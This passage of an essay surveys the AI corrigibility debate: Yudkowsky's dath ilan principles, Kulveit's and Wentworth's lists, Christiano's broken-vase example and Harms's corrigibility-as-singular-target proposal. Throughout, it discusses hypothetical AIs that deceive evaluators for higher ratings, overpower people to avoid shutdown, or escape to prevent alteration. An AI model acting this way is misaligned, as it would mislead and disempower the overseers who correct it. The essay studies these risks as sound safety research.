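The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and a co-author later tried to paraphrase both sides and find a crux. On their reading, Yudkowsky thinks corrigibility is significantly more complex than deception and works against effectiveness. In his view, an effective AI will be capable of deception by default because deception helps with almost any goal, whereas corrigibility requires many fine judgements about which ways of influencing people are acceptable. They read Ngo and Shah as expecting human preferences to appear throughout the training data, so that an AI will tend to pick up at least the basic ones, such as not wanting to be manipulated.

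Suppose a deceptive AI and a corrigible one would score equally well in training. Whichever is easier for training to find then has the advantage. If each extra bit of description halves the chance that training finds an AI, a corrigible AI that needs 20 more bits than the deceptive one starts at odds of about a million to one against. But if the AI already has most of the ideas that corrigibility requires, because it learned them while predicting what people write, the difference might be only two bits, or odds of four to one against, which developers might overcome with better oversight.

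Kokotajlo and his co-author thought each side was imagining a different kind of agent. If you imagine the code of an expected utility maximiser, you don't know what to add to make it corrigible, and the addition would probably be far longer than the original code. If you imagine a person, a loving but strict upbringing seems like it could make them corrigible. Someone objected that deferential people may really want survival and status, and would stop deferring once it no longer helped them get those things.

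They also listed an argument that AIs already hit narrow targets, such as writing coherent English. Shah said this was too favourable to him, because the question is why a system that is both effective and corrigible should be a much narrower target. His correction matters because Yudkowsky thinks that corrigibility, unlike English, gets in the way of other things an AI is learning.

### Yudkowsky sets an exercise

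Yudkowsky posted *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* in June 2022 in response to an argument about "AGI Ruin". The top-rated comment on "AGI Ruin" said that many other people could have written the list, and someone asked why he hadn't challenged them to. He set this kind of test in the new post, though he didn't think they persuade anyone.

Yudkowsky's "tag", his turn in a story that several people write together online, was about dath ilan, a fictional civilisation that has worked out how to build a limited AI in an emergency. He wrote about 2,200 words in an afternoon on the principles its designers would follow, and asked readers to write something better before he published them. He said that, as far as he knew, he had invented every principle of this kind except myopia and "quantilization", Jessica Taylor's method of keeping an AI from searching too hard for the best action.

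He published his list as part of the story, *Mad Investor Chaos*, and *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reprints it with a summary. These are some of its principles:

- **Taskishness.** The AI gets a job with limits on time, space, knowledge and effort. An enchanted broom that has to fill a cauldron should be as content with a 99.9% chance that it is full as with 99.99%, or it may flood the workshop.
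- **Mild optimisation.** The AI stops at the first adequate solution. Searching for the best one pushes some quantity to an extreme, and extreme conditions tend to break other things.
- **Low impact.** The AI avoids side effects that ordinary ways of doing the job wouldn't have. This is hard to define. An AI that simply minimised its impact might cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient died anyway.
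- **Abortability.** Everything the AI builds or plans has an off switch too. A switch that stops one broom is little use once the broom has enchanted others.
- **Behaviourism.** The AI doesn't model other minds in detail, partly because it might imagine a hostile one that could manipulate it.

The agent with the crane in MIRI's 2015 paper lacked abortability. In the story, dath ilan's researchers find it easy to make an AI that lets people press its off switch without trying to make them press it, which MIRI's researchers never managed to do. Many of the principles limit how hard the AI searches or what it may think about, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's view that corrigibility reduces planning power, though the loss may be acceptable if the AI can still do its one job.

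The last item, unlike the others, is about whether you could build an AI that understood corrigibility "as a compact general concept" and would supply whatever pieces its makers had left out. Such an AI might think of abortability by itself, and might see that surprising its operators for the sake of corrigibility wouldn't help them much. This general concept is the simple core, and nobody in dath ilan wants to put it into an AI they have to build quickly. They think anyone able to build something so deep and trust it should be building a better kind of AI.

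Christiano had described the same caution in 2017. Yudkowsky didn't want to rely on a core unless people could write it down and check it, because a principle that works well in a weak AI might have extreme consequences when a smarter one reconsiders it. Christiano expected corrigibility to shape how the AI reasons, rather than to be a principle it considers. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance of a clean concept that people could state in advance.

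### Kulveit's and Wentworth's lists

Jan Kulveit wrote fifteen items on corrigibility in about 40 minutes. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* explains that one of them penalises the AI if someone who knew its internal state could predict a lot about something far away, such as an asteroid, since that would suggest its actions had effects that far away. Another penalises it slightly for every computation, with the penalty rising steeply as it thinks more. A third gives it the final goal of not existing and makes finishing the task the easiest way to achieve that.

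One reply called this the best list so far. Another said the third idea would strongly encourage the AI to destroy the world, because that would be the only way to ensure nobody could rebuild the AI. Goldstein's shutdown-seeking AI has a similar weakness, since it is safe only while the easiest way for it to shut down is harmless.

John Wentworth spent an hour or two listing a few major principles. One is to stop at the first sign of trouble and give plenty of information about what went wrong. Under another, locality, the AI shouldn't affect, reason about or optimise anything outside a small region that contains neither people nor its own hardware. He noticed a conflict within locality, since an AI can't avoid accidental effects outside the region without thinking about what is there. He wanted the AI to report such conflicts and stop. He said an AI that followed all his principles probably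 wouldn't do anything directly useful at first, but its error messages would make its designers less confused. He also warned that designers who kept adjusting the AI until the errors disappeared might only be selecting for failures they couldn't see.

Wentworth said he didn't know which concept Yudkowsky meant by corrigibility, or even whether it was a single concept rather than a collection of properties that make the first failure less likely to kill everyone. The three lists agree on a good deal, including limits on how hard the AI searches and how far its effects spread, and a reader of the reprint thought their differences were mostly a matter of taste. But none of the lists derives its items from one idea. This is only weak evidence against a core, because Yudkowsky had asked for separate safeguards, though it does show that people can describe much of corrigible behaviour without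 finding one.

### The broken vase

Christiano thought a list was the wrong way to approach the subject. In a comment on Yudkowsky's challenge, he argued that corrigibility may be a "crisp" property if you look only at AIs that perform well in the judgement of the people evaluating them. His example was a helper who breaks a valuable vase while cleaning your house. With invented ratings out of 10, the options might look like this:

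| What the helper does | Your rating | Your rating if you knew everything |
|---|---|---|
| Tells you about the vase | 7 | 7 |
| Clears up the pieces and says nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Puts something else there and denies knowing about it | 1 | 1 |
| Buys a matching vase and invents an elaborate web of lies | 10 | 0 |

The helper can earn a good rating by being honest or by deceiving you completely. Partial deception earns a worse one, because you notice something is wrong. Christiano saw the same pattern with shutdown. An AI that turns itself off gets a good rating, one that tries to resist and fails gets a bad one, and one that overpowers you avoids a bad rating.

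He attributed the gap to how people behave. If you start to lose control, you will try to get it back, so you need only a vague idea of what it means to be informed and in control. Almost any line you draw between a rating of 7 and a rating of 10 therefore separates the same behaviours, and an AI that can predict your ratings should find the distinction easy to learn.

One commenter didn't see how the gap would keep an AI on the honest side, since the highest rating is on the dishonest side. Small training steps away from honesty would lower the rating, but an AI that plans ahead could jump across the gap. Christiano hadn't claimed that the gap would prevent this. He said some people hope training will settle at the corrigible end and have trouble leaving it, but he didn't think this would work robustly.

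A related objection was that two groups of behaviours may be separate along one dimension but connected in a space with many. Suppose you tell the helper not to bother you about broken glasses. It then stops mentioning cheap plates, then expensive ones, and later persuades you that you never much liked the vase, and you might rate every step highly. Christiano granted that helpers should sometimes save their owners' attention, but thought this wouldn't change which behaviours belong in which group. He couldn't define a space in which the two groups are separate, and said that if he could, "we'd probably be done".

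His example gives the best reason in the debate to think corrigibility is more than a list of good habits. It also shows how ordinary training could reward incorrigibility.

### Would a simple core be enough?

Even if Christiano is right about the cluster, Yudkowsky could still be right that corrigibility is anti-natural. A simple property is easier to describe, but whether it lasts depends on what else the AI wants. Similarly, the belief that 51 is prime takes one short sentence to state, but it conflicts with the rest of what a good mathematician knows about arithmetic.

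An AI that wants to cure cancer can use even a perfectly clear concept of corrigibility to work out exactly which exceptions would help it cure more cancer. It would have no other goal to make exceptions for if it wanted only to be corrigible. On this view, looking for the core matters less than making sure corrigibility is the AI's whole goal.

### An AI with no other goal

In 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, an approach called CAST, for "corrigibility as singular target". As Wiblin summarises his argument, earlier researchers treated corrigibility as a constraint on some other goal, and that other goal gave the AI reasons to resist shutdown. In Harms's version, the AI sees itself as a flawed tool and tries to give its principal, the person it serves, more power to fix it. He thinks almost any other useful goal would lead an AI to protect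 that goal. A nearly corrigible AI should therefore help people make it fully corrigible, as in Christiano's basin.

But Harms doesn't expect corrigibility to appear automatically in an AI trained to satisfy people's immediate preferences. In his example, Alice has written on her blog that ice cream cheers her up. She is sad when she sends her AI out for groceries, and a sale leaves it with money to spare. A reader guessed that a fully aligned AI would buy ice cream but a corrigible one wouldn't, and Harms agreed. Christiano's act-based agent might well buy it too, since Alice would probably be pleased. The purchase is harmless, but an AI that acts on its own guesses about what people want takes a decision away from them.

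A critic asked why an AI that cared only about being corrected would do anything useful, such as fetching an apple in Minecraft. Harms answered that obedience follows from corrigibility. When you tell the AI to fetch the apple, you are correcting what it is about to do, and if it ignored you, you would have less power over it. This argument works for direct orders, but it is less clear what the AI should do when obeying someone would reduce their power over it, as when they order it to accept no further corrections.

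The same critic preferred to keep separate safeguards, such as low impact, in case developers got the main goal slightly wrong. The critic asked what would happen if killing someone's parents somehow made the AI more corrigible. A supporter of the proposal suggested giving the AI the safeguards as standing orders that corrigibility would override in any conflict. That would help in ordinary cases but not in the critic's, where a mistaken version of corrigibility would override the safeguard.

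The critic also doubted that any design could remove the anti-naturality, since an AI thinking flexibly about how to build a nanofactory could still notice that escaping would stop people from altering it. Under Harms's proposal, the AI would have no reason to want to stop them, but only if it had learned exactly the goal he proposes. Harms agreed that his proposal doesn't solve the problems of rewarding the wrong thing, learning the wrong goal from the right rewards, or seeing inside the AI. He hopes that a nearly corrigible AI would help people with these problems instead of fighting them. He thinks his approach is close to necessary for AGI to go well, but not sufficient.

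In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) restated the proposal as a vision for foundation models, the large general-purpose networks that companies adapt to many uses. Harms said in his interview with Wiblin that essentially nobody had followed it up with experiments, that there were no benchmarks or training runs, and that he was looking for collaborators. In practice, developers would reward a model for behaviour such as being willing to shut down or give up power. A model whose only goal was high ratings would behave the same way while people were watching, so an experiment would have to test for more than this behaviour. Researchers could train models with small, known faults in their corrigibility, give them chances to hide the faults, and see whether the models help to remove them.
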